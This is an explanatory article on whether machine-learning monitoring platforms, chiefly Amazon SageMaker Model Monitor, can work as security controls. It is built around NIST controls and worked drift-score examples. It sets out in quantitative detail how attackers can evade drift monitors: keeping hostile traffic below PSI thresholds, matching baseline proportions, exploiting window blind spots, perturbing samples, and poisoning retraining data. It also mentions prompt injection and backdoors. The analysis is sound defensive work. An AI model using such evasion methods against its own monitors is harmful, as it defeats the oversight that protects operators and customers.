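# Can AI model monitoring platforms serve as security controls?

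## What monitoring platforms measure and what a security control must do

A model monitoring platform, which vendors often call an observability platform, is software that collects the inputs, outputs and operating data of AI models in use and reports changes in them. Companies adopted this software to catch accidents, such as a broken data feed or a customer base that slowly stops resembling the one a model learned from. An attack can also alter a model's inputs or outputs, so companies now look to the same software to catch attackers. Whether it can do that depends on what it records and on what security practice requires of a security control. A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a defined attack and can be tested to see whether it works.

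### What a platform collects after deployment

A machine learning model learns patterns from past data and applies them to new data. A lender might train one on several years of loan records, test it on records held back from training, and then deploy it by connecting it to the live system that receives real applications. Engineers keep monitoring the model after deployment because tests cannot cover every situation it will meet, and the world that produced the training data keeps changing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources on this practice. Engineers add code to the running system to record the model's inputs and predictions, then compute figures from them that reveal departures from expected behaviour.

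Telemetry is the general name for the records a running system emits about itself. For the lender's model, it would include each applicant's income, debts and recent credit enquiries, the default risk the model predicted, and the time it took to answer (its latency). Platforms also track the load on processors and memory, which drives cost, and check the data for missing values and wrong formats.

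The correct answer is the most useful record, but it often arrives late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year. If the model is accurate, about five will default, but the lender can't count them until the year is over. In the meantime, it compares today's applicants with those in the development data and hopes that a model that suited the old population still suits a similar one. Naveed and colleagues found that engineers across the field use shifts in inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy when correct answers are missing. Some also track the model's confidence scores, or run a second model on the same task and look for disagreements.

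Applications built on large language models, such as a customer-service assistant, need a different kind of record, because one request can set off several steps. The assistant may fetch two help pages, call a tool that looks up an order, send everything to the model and then write a reply. A trace links the prompts, model calls, tool calls and answers from that request in a single record. *AI observability vs. AI monitoring*, by the software company Tines, uses traces to distinguish monitoring from observability, which many people treat as synonyms. In its usage, monitoring raises an alert when a known quantity such as latency, cost or token usage (the amount of text processed) crosses a threshold, while observability supplies the traces and other context that let an engineer work out why the model gave a particular answer. *Monitoring and Observability for Models*, a chapter in an O'Reilly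 handbook on running machine learning reliably, draws the line slightly differently. It treats observability as a property of the software itself, and says that well-written software emits data from which people can correctly infer its behaviour.

The distinction matters for security because a request can run quickly, cheaply and without errors and still return a harmful answer. Tines lists prompt injection, text planted in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator, among the failures that threshold alerts miss. Tines sells software for acting on alerts, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but this point doesn't depend on its word, because latency doesn't measure the content of a reply. The trace does contain the planted text, but a person or a program still has to recognise it.

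### Drift and how platforms score it

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. Data drift would occur if the lender began to advertise at universities and its applicants became younger and poorer than those in the training data, while people with a given income and debt repaid as reliably as before. Concept drift would occur if the applicants stayed the same but rents in the region rose, and people with the same income and debt started to default more often. Comparing old and new inputs can reveal the data drift but not the concept drift, which the lender discovers only when the defaults come in. A third term, label drift, refers to a shift in the mix of outcomes or predictions, which usually accompanies some other change.

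To measure data drift, a platform needs a baseline, a stored picture of normal data. One common score is the Population Stability Index, or PSI, which du Pisanie and colleagues describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. An analyst divides a variable such as income into ranges, writes q for the share of the baseline that falls in each range and p for the share of current data in it, and adds up over all ranges:

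PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Each term is zero where the two shares are equal and positive where they differ, because (p − q) and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. The sum expands to Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ q ln(q/p). These are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two distributions, a standard measure from information theory, taken in each direction. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines the index in this form.

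Suppose four income ranges each held 25% of applicants in the baseline and now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The four terms are about 0.071, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137, which add up to a PSI of about 0.23. More than half of that comes from the range whose share fell from 25% to 10%.

By convention, a score below about 0.1 means little change, a score between 0.1 and 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher means a major one. The applicants' score of 0.23 is therefore a moderate shift, but *Metric Hub* puts the upper level at 0.2 and would class it as a significant change. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that rules of thumb like these are hard to justify statistically. The alternative is to simulate many samples from an unchanged population, see what scores chance alone produces, and raise an alarm above that level. However, du Pisanie and colleagues point out that with very large samples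 a statistical test can flag differences of no practical importance.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two approaches can be. When p and q are close, PSI is nearly Σ (p − q)²/q, the chi-square statistic divided by the number of customers. With ten ranges, a fixed baseline and 10,000 customers, chance alone pushes the score above 0.0017 only about one time in twenty, so the customary threshold of 0.1 is about sixty times the statistical limit. With 100 customers, an unchanged population would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. An engineer who copies the threshold from a manual may therefore not notice that it misses shifts well beyond chance in a large stream of data and often raises false alarms in a small one.

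A high score also doesn't show what caused it. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that enters the market and runs a check on every potential customer for its marketing. Each person now has one more enquiry on file, so the model predicts a higher risk for them, though nobody's actual risk has changed. This can look the same in population measures as a real change in who is applying, so a person has to investigate. Shifts can also cancel out. If one attribute lowers applicants' predicted risk and another raises it, the average prediction may not change, and an analyst who watches only that average will wrongly conclude that nothing has happened. In the credit case the cancellation is a coincidence, but someone who knows which figure the analyst watches could arrange it.

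The people who built this field had little reason to worry about attackers. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the most common reason for monitoring was the gradual decay of a model's performance, cited by 28% of industry sources and 13% of academic ones. Security and privacy attacks were among the motives that each appeared in 5% or fewer. The review excludes language models, where prompt injection has made attackers a much greater concern for monitoring teams, so its figures describe the platforms' origins better than they describe every product now on sale.

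### What makes a measure a security control

Security has its own, older catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies work from it, and other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. It groups controls into families with short codes. SI-4, for example, is the system monitoring control in the system and information integrity (SI) family. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, a page from the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, still carries the text of SI-4 nearly word for word in a catalogue version last modified in May 2026.

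NIST's catalogue of controls addresses human error and natural disasters as well as attacks, so a drift monitor might well qualify as a control because it guards against accidents. The disputed claim is the narrower one that it protects against attacks.

A security control can prevent harm, detect an attack, or correct the damage. For example, a server can prevent harm by refusing to load a model file that lacks a valid signature. An alert can detect an attack, during or after it, by reporting that the file on the server changed overnight. Engineers can then correct the damage by restoring the old file and canceling the password that the intruder used. A drift score can at best detect an attack, because it is only meaningful over a batch of records, and by then the model has answered every request in the batch. Prevention requires a component in the request path, such as a guardrail, which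 can block or change an input or output while the system is still serving the request.

Five questions follow from NIST's catalogue for any platform that a company wants to count as a security control:

1. Which attack does it cover? (SI-4, system monitoring)
2. Does it still detect that attack, in time, when the attacker adapts? (SI-4 again, with its provisions on speed and testing)
3. Are its records safe from the attacker? (AU-9, protection of audit information)
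4. Does it verify where models and files came from and that they are unchanged? (SR-4, provenance, and SI-7, integrity)
5. Does an alert lead to action by someone responsible? (IR-4, incident handling)

Under SI-4, an organisation monitors its systems for attacks and signs of attacks according to objectives it sets. If an objective is to detect when one customer sends enough queries to copy the model, it names an attack, and an engineer can work out which telemetry would show it. Detecting shifts in applicants' incomes is also a monitoring objective, but it names no attack, even though both objectives may use the same statistics. An optional addition to SI-4 has organisations profile their common traffic and event patterns and use the profiles to tune their monitoring devices. These profiles resemble a drift baseline, so looking for unusual patterns is compatible with SI-4. However, a drift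 alert usually lacks a stated link between the unusual pattern and something an attacker does.

No single control covers the second question, so the answer draws on several passages. Additions to SI-4 call for analysis in near real time and for regular tests of the monitoring tools. NIST's control on malicious code, SI-3, describes programs that change their signature whenever they replicate, so a scanner looking for the old signature may miss the new copy. An addition to SI-3 describes testing the scanner by introducing a known, harmless piece of code and verifying both that the scanner detects it and that the incident report goes out. The equivalent for a model monitor would be a staged attack. A fair test would stage it twice, the second time with a tester who knows the thresholds, to check that the monitor doesn't catch only attackers who are unaware of it. How fast detection must be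 depends on the attack. A daily score may be quick enough to catch someone who feeds false records into a lender's data over several months, but it is too slow to stop one planted sentence that makes an assistant send a customer's file to a stranger.

Investigators rely on audit records, which gives an intruder a reason to tamper with them. AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when any of these occurs. Its enhancements add write-once storage, a repository on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, and a second person's approval before anyone deletes or moves a record. NIST warns that people with privileged access who are themselves being audited can suppress or edit the evidence. It also counts log settings as audit information. By the same logic, a monitoring platform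 should guard its baseline and alert thresholds as carefully as its logs, because anyone who can rewrite the baseline can make any traffic look normal. The platform should also keep its traces confidential, since they contain customers' prompts and any internal documents the assistant fetched, which are worth stealing.

The fourth question requires both integrity and provenance, which are easily confused. For integrity, SI-7 relies on tools such as cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file; if anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A matching fingerprint shows that today's model file is the one approved last month, but not that the file deserved approval. That requires provenance, which NIST defines in SR-4 as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. A digital signature helps connect integrity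 to provenance because it ties the fingerprint to the holder of a particular key.

Drift scores supply neither kind of evidence, since they are calculated from a model's behaviour, not from its file. However, in SR-4, NIST lists monitoring for performance outside specification among the ways to check that a component is genuine, because such performance can indicate tampering or counterfeits. A sudden fall in accuracy is therefore a legitimate reason to check the hash. But nothing in the catalogue supports inferring from normal accuracy that a model is untouched, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep accuracy normal.

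The last question concerns people more than software. Incident handling under IR-4 runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and it involves many parts of an organisation, from system owners to lawyers. Under an addition to SI-4, organisations notify incident responders, identified by name or by role, and take the least disruptive action that will end the suspicious event. An addition to IR-4 provides for automatic shutdown, but notes that this may conflict with the need to keep the system running. Tines argues that many observability efforts only display results on a dashboard, which gives operators one more queue to watch, and that teams often skip the final step of checking that the response worked. The article offers no measurements for either claim and recommends Tines' own product as the remedy, but IR-4 is meant to close the gap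 it describes. Drift alerts also tend to reach the wrong people. Data scientists receive them and naturally respond by retraining the model on recent data, which is sensible if the drift was accidental but can train the model on whatever an attacker sent if it was not.

### Accidents and attackers

All five questions arise because an attacker, unlike an accident, can react to the alarm. Students do not limit their applications to stay below the lender's alert threshold of 0.25, and the timing of a rent increase does not depend on when the analyst is on holiday. If a detector caught 95 of the last 100 accidental shifts, an engineer can reasonably expect it to catch a similar share of the next 100, provided they resemble the earlier ones. But an attacker who can study the detector will look for the kinds of shift it misses and use them every time, so the 95% figure gives little guidance about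 how well it will catch attacks. An attacker can also set off the alarm with harmless anomalies until the staff raise the threshold or stop reading the alerts.

A monitoring tool built to detect accidents can also work quite well against some attackers. NIST distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks, and someone who sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies may know nothing about any one company's monitor. The tool becomes less effective as the attacker learns more about it.

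The cyclic redundancy check, one of the integrity tools listed under SI-7, is an older example of the same problem. It is a short number sent with a file so that the receiver can tell whether noise on the line has corrupted it. The check is very good at this because noise rarely leaves the file and the number matching. But a person who alters the file on purpose can compute a new number and send that instead.

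## Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor: a pipeline built for drift

SageMaker is Amazon's cloud service for building and running machine learning models, and Model Monitor is its tool for checking models after deployment. Amazon launched Model Monitor in December 2019 to detect data drift and a year later added checks for bias and for changes in which inputs drive a prediction. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool's design and more than two years of use by customers in finance, retail, telecommunications and other industries. The product was still current in mid-2026, when Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, offered a module, *SageMaker Model Monitoring*, that sets up all four types of monitor. Because Amazon's engineers published how each stage works, readers can trace what an attack would leave in the records.

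### From a request to an alert

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples hosts its model on a SageMaker endpoint, a network address that receives loan applications and returns risk scores. The lender turns on data capture and chooses what percentage of requests to keep. The endpoint writes those requests and the model's responses to its local disk, and a background program uploads them to hourly folders in S3, Amazon's storage service. The sample code in Amazon's paper captures 100% of requests, but customers can lower the share to save on storage and computing. Nigenda and colleagues measured changes of less than 1% in the endpoint's processor and memory use. Capture covers only the model's inputs and outputs, so customers can turn it on without changing the model's code.

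The lender then supplies a baseline dataset, normally the model's training data. A processing job calculates statistics for each column, and AWS's software suggests constraints, which are limits that live data should stay within. Constraints can also apply to the model's performance. In one AWS example, recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) should not drop below 0.571.

A scheduled job compares the captured data with this baseline, typically every hour. Some checks are simple rules that look for a missing column, a wrong data type or a category not in the baseline. For example, one financial institution made the age field on its loan form optional, and the monitor reported the change to the people who maintained the model.

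For numerical data, the job has two drift tests. One compares the means of the old and new data, and the other compares their whole distributions by finding the largest gap between them:

distance = max |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p and q are the same shares as in the PSI formula. In the earlier example of four income ranges, the largest gap was 15 percentage points, so the distance is 0.15. PSI adds up the changes in all four ranges, but this measure depends only on the largest.

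Both tests use a tolerance, ε. The job estimates how likely it is that the new data came from a distribution within ε of the baseline, and reports drift if this is very unlikely. This avoids both problems with PSI thresholds described earlier, because a trivial difference in a huge dataset stays within ε and a large difference among 100 applicants may still be consistent with chance.

The other three monitors examine the model's behaviour. The model quality monitor compares predictions with correct answers, which the lender has to upload with an identifier matching each one to its original request. For loans, the correct answers can take a year to become available. The bias monitor compares outcomes between groups of applicants. The attribution monitor uses SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, to check whether the inputs still rank in the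 same order of importance as in training.

The ranking score is called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It takes each input's importance in training, divides it by a number that grows with the input's position in the new ranking, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by what the original ranking would give. Suppose that income, debt and recent enquiries had importance scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in training:

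- If income and debt swap places, NDCG falls to about 0.87.
- If debt and enquiries swap places, it falls only to about 0.97.

Model Monitor raises an alert when the score falls below 0.9, so it would report the first swap but not the second. If the order stays the same, the score is still exactly 1, even if income's importance falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

The job writes any violations to S3 and sends metrics to CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service, where users can set alarms to notify an operator. The performance checks also allow a margin for chance variation. In one sample report, which covers only four records, the average error is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the error would have to exceed about 0.73 before the system raised an alert. The margin shrinks as the number of records grows.

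Model Monitor analyzes data in hourly batches, although the title of Amazon's paper refers to "real-time insights". Amazon delays each job by a random period of up to 20 minutes so that customers' jobs don't all start at once. A request that arrives just after two o'clock therefore waits between 60 and 80 minutes before its analysis begins. The sample code then allows the job up to an hour to run.

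### Five attacks on the lender's model

Now suppose the lender captures every request, runs all four monitors hourly, sets alarms on their results and recalculates the baseline whenever it retrains the model. The table shows how five attacks would probably appear in its records. The entries are inferences from Amazon's published design, not test results.

| Attack | Record that would change | How soon | Would an alert fire? |
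|---|---|---|---|
| A few applications crafted to get a wrong approval | Stored requests and answers, but hardly any change in hourly statistics | Analysis starts within about 80 minutes | Very unlikely, unless an application breaks a format rule |
| A replaced model file | Attribution and bias scores, then accuracy | Hours for the scores, up to a year for accuracy | Only if the new model treats ordinary applicants differently |
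| False records added slowly to the retraining data | Applicant statistics if the records pass through the endpoint, then accuracy after retraining | Weeks or months | Unlikely, because each change is small and retraining renews the baseline |
| Bulk queries to copy the model | Number of requests, and applicant statistics if the queries look unusual | One to three hours | Possibly, if the queries are numerous and unlike real applications |
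| Malicious code in the serving container, the software package that runs the model | None, if the model's answers stay the same | Never in these records | No |

The first attack is hard to detect because the drift tests examine a whole hour of traffic. If an attacker sends a fraction f of the requests and everyone else's match the baseline, no range's share of the total can change by more than f. If an endpoint receives 10,000 genuine requests an hour and has a tolerance of 0.1, an attacker could add 1,000 queries an hour, or 24,000 a day, without moving any range by more than 9.1 percentage points. That is far more than a few crafted applications require, and it may be enough to copy a simple model. The test on means is more sensitive to extreme values, but the attacker can avoid sending them.

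The same problem affects text. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer uses Model Monitor to look for drift in the messages sent to a language model. The customer's code turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, scores the message's similarity to the training texts, and averages the scores over an hour. If ordinary messages score 0.80 and one message in a thousand contains a planted instruction and scores 0.20, the average falls by only 0.0006.

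The replaced model and the malicious code can go undetected because Model Monitor, like any drift score, checks a model's behaviour rather than its files. A replacement that gives the usual answers to ordinary applicants would leave Model Monitor's statistics unchanged, and code that steals passwords may not affect loan decisions. A company has to run integrity and provenance checks separately.

Slow poisoning exploits the pipeline's normal maintenance. If the attacker's records become part of the next training set, they also become part of the next baseline, so the monitor treats them as normal. If the attacker instead inserts them directly into the training database, the endpoint never receives them, so it has nothing to capture until the retrained model goes into service.

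### Why security came second

Amazon designed the service for people who maintain models. Nigenda and colleagues write that a data scientist usually sets the rules, and that they wanted the system to suit customers with any level of expertise. They describe three main problems for monitoring to address: changing data, changing relationships between inputs and outcomes, and operational mistakes such as a switch from feet to inches. They mention fraud, spam and phishing only as reasons why those relationships change quickly and models need frequent retraining. NIST's control on system monitoring would require a monitor whose objective is to detect a particular attack, and none of the four monitors has that objective.

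That purpose also affects what happens after an alert. An operator might roll back a faulty software update, or the notification might start retraining automatically, but neither response involves an incident responder.

One of Amazon's experiments relies heavily on new data being free of tampering. Nigenda and colleagues simulated a model whose correct answers changed over time, and compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever recent errors passed a threshold. The second method gave lower errors for the same number of retrainings. However, every retraining in the simulation made the model match the true relationship perfectly. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of costs, but a model retrained on poisoned data would learn a false relationship, and could learn it sooner if it were retrained more often.

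Sampling makes sense for accidents too. If a broken data feed affects every application, a 10% sample will contain plenty of examples. But if an attacker sends five crafted applications, there is a 59% chance that the sample will contain none of them. Capturing every application removes this risk, but the customer pays to store and analyse a lot of data that adds little to its estimates of drift.

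Scheduled jobs have a similar advantage when a problem persists. When Nigenda and colleagues tested the bias monitor on public census data, about 200 records gave the right result more than 80% of the time if the bias was either high or within acceptable limits. Accuracy was slightly lower for medium bias, and close to 100% in most settings with about 2,000 records. They chose a sample size of 200 because it was often sufficient. If each hourly check has an 80% chance of detecting a lasting problem, and the checks are independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row is less than 1%, but an attacker who finishes within an hour faces only one check.

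Setting a threshold means balancing missed problems against false alarms. Engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, report that standard tests for a difference between two datasets raise too many alerts when nobody has worked out what normal variation looks like. Raising the threshold works well if the small shifts are harmless, but it also lets an attacker make larger changes without triggering an alert. Security teams may accept more false alarms than data scientists would if a single missed attack could be very expensive.

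Finally, Model Monitor relies on complete and accurate records. Amazon's requirements include secure storage, but its design also lets customers' own programs and outside monitoring tools read the stored data, and each tool with access needs protection too. The capture process also starts on the endpoint's own disk. Malicious code that could reach this disk might delete or change a request before the upload, and the scheduled job would then analyse the incomplete or altered data.

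### How much monitoring research concerns attackers

Amazon's priorities are typical of the field. The earlier review by Naveed and colleagues, which left out language models, found that robustness made up 6% of what academic sources monitored and 2% of what industry sources monitored. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working under unexpected conditions, which include ordinary noise and unfamiliar data as well as adversarial inputs, so even these small figures overstate the attention to attackers. Privacy monitoring appeared in three academic studies and no industry ones. One of the three estimated the risk that a model's outputs would reveal whose records were in its training data.

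Leest and colleagues examined 94 studies and focused on information from outside the model, such as records of software changes or marketing campaigns. They argue that most research is too narrowly focused on inputs, predictions and correct answers. In their main example, a website suddenly receives fewer visits from younger users, which might be due to a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data feed. An attacker who suppresses or fakes visits would be a fourth possibility. Leest and colleagues do mention attackers in discussing data validation, where a rule violation may indicate either a broken data transformation or deliberate poisoning.

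The position has changed somewhat with the spread of language models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, this time including language models. Its list of 15 monitored properties has no separate entry for security and places adversarial behaviour under safety, with harmful outputs and policy breaches. Safety was among the properties that sources monitored most often, largely because many products now include guardrails for language models. But most of this coverage comes from vendors and other sources outside academic journals, and none of the 19 challenges in the review concerns an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

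The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues also shows that little is known about whether these products work. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine reported tests in live use. Amazon's paper is stronger than most because it includes both measurements and experience with customers. But its experiments cover bias, retraining and the overhead of data collection, and none includes an attacker.

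The same review divides an AI system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application. No source monitored all five, and the infrastructure that runs the model received the least attention. Malicious code in a serving container would run in that layer.

These reviews probably understate how much academic work exists on attacks. The first review excluded papers that only described a technique for detecting drift or unfamiliar inputs, and the 2026 review required evidence that practitioners had developed or used a method. Both cite an older review that treats detecting adversarial inputs as one of three main types of monitoring. Researchers have therefore developed some relevant techniques, but few appear in the accounts of monitoring practice that these reviews collected.

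### What the platform can offer a security team

Some attacks do disturb the statistics. Someone trying to copy a model may send random combinations of income and debt that real applicants rarely have, and enough of them would trigger a drift alert. Clumsily poisoned records may contain unknown categories or leave required fields blank. If an intruder replaces the lender's model with one that relies on different inputs, the attribution monitor could reveal the change within hours, long before the first defaults. If the company already runs the monitors, these alerts add little expense for the security team, but someone has to tell the team when one fires.

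The stored data may be more useful than the alerts. Suppose the lender learns in June that an intruder had access to its servers in March. Investigators can run the applications captured since March through a copy of the approved model and compare its scores with those the endpoint returned. Differences would point to a replaced model and help to date the change, even if no drift alert had fired. The comparison is harder with models that give slightly different answers each time, and a model with a backdoor may differ only when an input contains the trigger. If the lender captured every request and kept them all long enough, the stored data could still include a trigger that someone has already used.

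A security team can also add its own tests, because Model Monitor lets customers replace the standard analysis with their own code. About a third of customers do so, mostly to analyze images, text or other data that the standard checks don't cover. A security team could use its own code to look for thousands of nearly identical applications, a common sign that someone is probing a model's decision boundary. To find out who sent them, the team would need to match the captured requests with the endpoint's access logs.

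## Drift detectors under deliberate attack

Amazon's published design suggests that a few hostile requests would hardly change an hourly statistic. For PSI, it is easy to calculate how many it would take. Suppose a monitor divides applicants' incomes into ten ranges that each held 10% of the baseline. An attacker sends requests that all state an income in one of these ranges and make up a share a of the traffic, while everyone else's incomes match the baseline. The share of traffic in the attacker's range rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9a, and the share in each of the other nine falls to 0.1(1 − a). The PSI formula then gives:

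PSI = 0.9a [ln(1 + 9a) − ln(1 − a)]

| Attacker's share of traffic | Requests in a batch of 10,000 | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.019 |
| 12.5% | 1,250 | 0.10 |
| 21% | 2,100 | 0.25 |

An attacker can supply about one request in eight before the score reaches the usual lower threshold of 0.1, and about one in five before it reaches 0.25. When the attacker's share of requests, a, is small, the score is roughly 9a², so halving that share cuts the score to about a quarter.

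If the alarm used the statistical limit of 0.0017 for 10,000 customers, the attacker would reach it with about 140 requests instead of 1,250. But someone who wants a handful of wrongly approved loans needs far fewer than 50 requests, and even 50 would trigger an alarm in only about one batch in seven, compared with one in twenty when nobody is attacking.

This attacker is also careless, because all the requests fall in one range. If the attacker spreads them over the ten ranges in the same proportions as the baseline, PSI is zero even if every request is hostile. The attacker does not have to imitate real applicants closely, because a monitor that calculates PSI for one variable at a time does not measure how the variables combine. Requests that pair high incomes with small debts and low incomes with large debts could leave the PSI for both variables at zero, even if real applicants rarely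 have those combinations.

PSI can also be too sensitive. du Pisanie and colleagues note that if a category appears in one population but not the other, the score becomes infinite. Unless the software corrects for this, one request with an unusual value would set off the alarm. That would catch a clumsy attacker, but a patient one could easily use it to produce false alarms.

Concept drift, which comparisons of inputs can't reveal, gives an attacker another way to stay hidden. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested a combination of indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the correct answers. The indicators detected every change he introduced into the inputs, but never a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs stayed the same. He notes that fraudsters have a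 reason to create this situation by keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. Solozobov is a single independent researcher, but his result is what theory predicts.

### Changes that window comparisons miss

The PSI example compares one batch with one baseline, but many detectors run continuously and compare two windows of data, such as the last 24 hours and the 24 hours before that. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that common versions of this method cannot detect some kinds of drift, and identifies which kinds.

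Their main theorem removes the usual statistical difficulties. It assumes that the detector has unlimited data in every window and uses a perfect measure of difference, so it never mistakes chance for drift. Let f(t) be the share of records of some kind, such as applications with an income above $100,000, that arrive at time t. The detector misses a change if, for every kind of record and every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares:

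average of f over W₁ = average of f over W₂

If nothing changes, f is constant and the two averages are always equal. But f can also vary in ways that keep them equal, and the possibilities depend on how the detector chooses its windows:

- A detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows of the same length misses any change that repeats at exactly that interval.
- A detector that compares a sliding window with a fixed reference period also misses repeating changes, provided that their average matches the average in the reference period.
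- A detector whose reference period keeps growing misses changes during the initial period if the data afterwards stays constant at that period's average.

Suppose the lender's detector compares each 24 hours with the previous 24. If one group applies by day and a very different group by night, the data changes completely twice a day. But every 24-hour window contains the same mix of the two groups, so the detector reports no drift.

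A simpler weakness of detectors that process data in batches is that they can miss any change that averages out within a batch. For example, the distribution tests in SageMaker Model Monitor's hourly jobs would not detect an unusual mix of applications in the first half of an hour if the mix in the second half offset it.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with 500 runs for each setting. One stream repeated every 100 records. Neither a detector with two sliding windows of 100 records nor one with a fixed reference period of 100 records found the drift in it. When they lengthened the reference period to 150 records, the detector found the drift at once, but they could construct a different stream that evaded the detector even with the longer period. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

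An attacker would have some difficulty exploiting these blind spots. Adding hostile requests to a previously stable stream changes the average when the attack begins, and a detector with enough data could notice. To keep the averages equal, the attacker would also have to withdraw some traffic, which requires controlling a good part of the stream, or at least having traffic in it when the lender recorded the baseline. But real detectors have alarm thresholds, so the averages only need to be close. Hinder and colleagues caution that such streams may be numerically unstable, and their artificial data doesn't show how often an attacker could produce one in practice.

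Combining detectors can reduce the problem, since a change escapes only if it falls within all their blind spots. For example, a change that repeats every 24 hours and every seven hours must repeat every hour, so a lender that ran sliding windows of both lengths would miss far fewer patterns than with either alone. Hinder and colleagues also identify a class of detectors that avoid this weakness by looking for any change inside a single window instead of comparing the averages of two windows.

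A blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues applied their method to pressure readings from a water network, where engineers want to find leaks but expect demand to vary over the week. The detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it ignored the weekly pattern and mainly flagged the leak.

### Attackers who alter the whole sample

In the theorem, the measure of difference is perfect and the attacker exploits the choice of data. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines the reverse case, in which the attacker exploits the measure. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records come from the same distribution. Its power is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one.

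Xu and colleagues tried six such tests on five datasets, including images and physics measurements. The attacker knew every detail of the tests and could make small changes to every record in one of the two sets. Without an attack, most tests detected the difference between the sets every time or nearly every time. On a set of small photographs, five of the six detected it every time without an attack, but only 8% to 28% of the time under attack. To a person, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

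Combining the tests helped less than Hinder and colleagues' argument might suggest. Xu and colleagues raised an alarm if any of the six tests detected a difference, but their attack targeted all six at once and reduced the combination's power from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.85, depending on the dataset. Hinder and colleagues' argument assumes a perfect measure, so combined detectors with different windows miss only the patterns that escape all of them. But Xu and colleagues' tests were imperfect measures of the same two samples, and small changes could make several of them fail together.

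A new test trained on examples of the attack kept a power of 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.91 on the photographs. On two other datasets, its power under attack was only 0.23 and zero, and it also detected fewer differences when there was no attack. A company would have to try the same hardening on loan applications to know whether it works there.

Xu and colleagues' attacker wanted only to hide a difference between two samples. Most attackers also want the model to make a particular mistake, which can force them to make larger changes. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether these aims conflict. They trained a neural network on Bodmas, a public dataset, to separate malicious from benign Windows programs. They then altered the measured features of the malicious programs so that the network would classify them as benign. To measure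 drift, they compared the network's scores for the malware before and after the changes.

As they allowed larger changes, evasion and drift rose together:

| Altered malware classified as benign | PSI of the classifier's scores |
|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.103 |
| 5.2% | 0.175 |
| 22.4% | 0.328 |
| 72.0% | 0.511 |

The success rate counts every altered program that the network called benign, including any it would have missed anyway. Since the network was about 95% accurate before the attack, many of the successes in the top row may be ordinary errors. By the time the attack worked on a quarter of the malware, PSI was well above 0.25.

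Acharya and Zhang then added a penalty to keep the altered batch statistically close to the original. One version let 94.9% of the malware through with a PSI of 0.333. The attacker got more evasion with less drift, but the PSI was still above the usual alarm levels. Other versions kept drift very low, but evasion stayed at around 3%.

These results favor the defender partly because the attacker altered all of the malware and the comparison left out benign programs. When altered records are mixed with unaltered ones, PSI falls at least in proportion to the altered share. If the attacker had altered only one malicious program in ten, the score of 0.511 would have fallen to about 0.05 or less, although 72% of the altered programs would still have got through. Including benign traffic would lower the score further. However, the attacker had full access to the network, which many real attackers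 lack.

### Detectors that ignore the classifier

Attackers send trial requests to find out what a classifier accepts, then send the requests that worked, so the drift they cause depends on the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argued that most drift detectors overlook this. The detectors' designers treat drift as independent of the classifier so that the same detector can serve any application.

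MD3, an earlier method by Sethi and Kantardzic, monitors the records the classifier is uncertain about, because changes there are likely to affect its accuracy. It raises fewer false alarms than a detector that reports every change in the inputs. But an attacker who has studied the classifier can evade MD3 by sending only requests that the classifier will confidently accept, since these fall outside the uncertain region.

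Their proposed remedy is a second, hidden model. Before deployment, the defender ranks the input variables by importance and divides them between two classifiers so that both can do the task well. One classifier makes the decisions. The other makes predictions that are kept secret, and the monitor counts how often the two disagree. Suppose the lender's main model uses income and recent enquiries, while the hidden model uses debt and length of employment. An attacker who experiments with applications can learn which incomes lead to approval, but changing the length of employment will have no visible effect. The main model will then tend to approve the crafted applications while the hidden one rejects them, so disagreements will increase.

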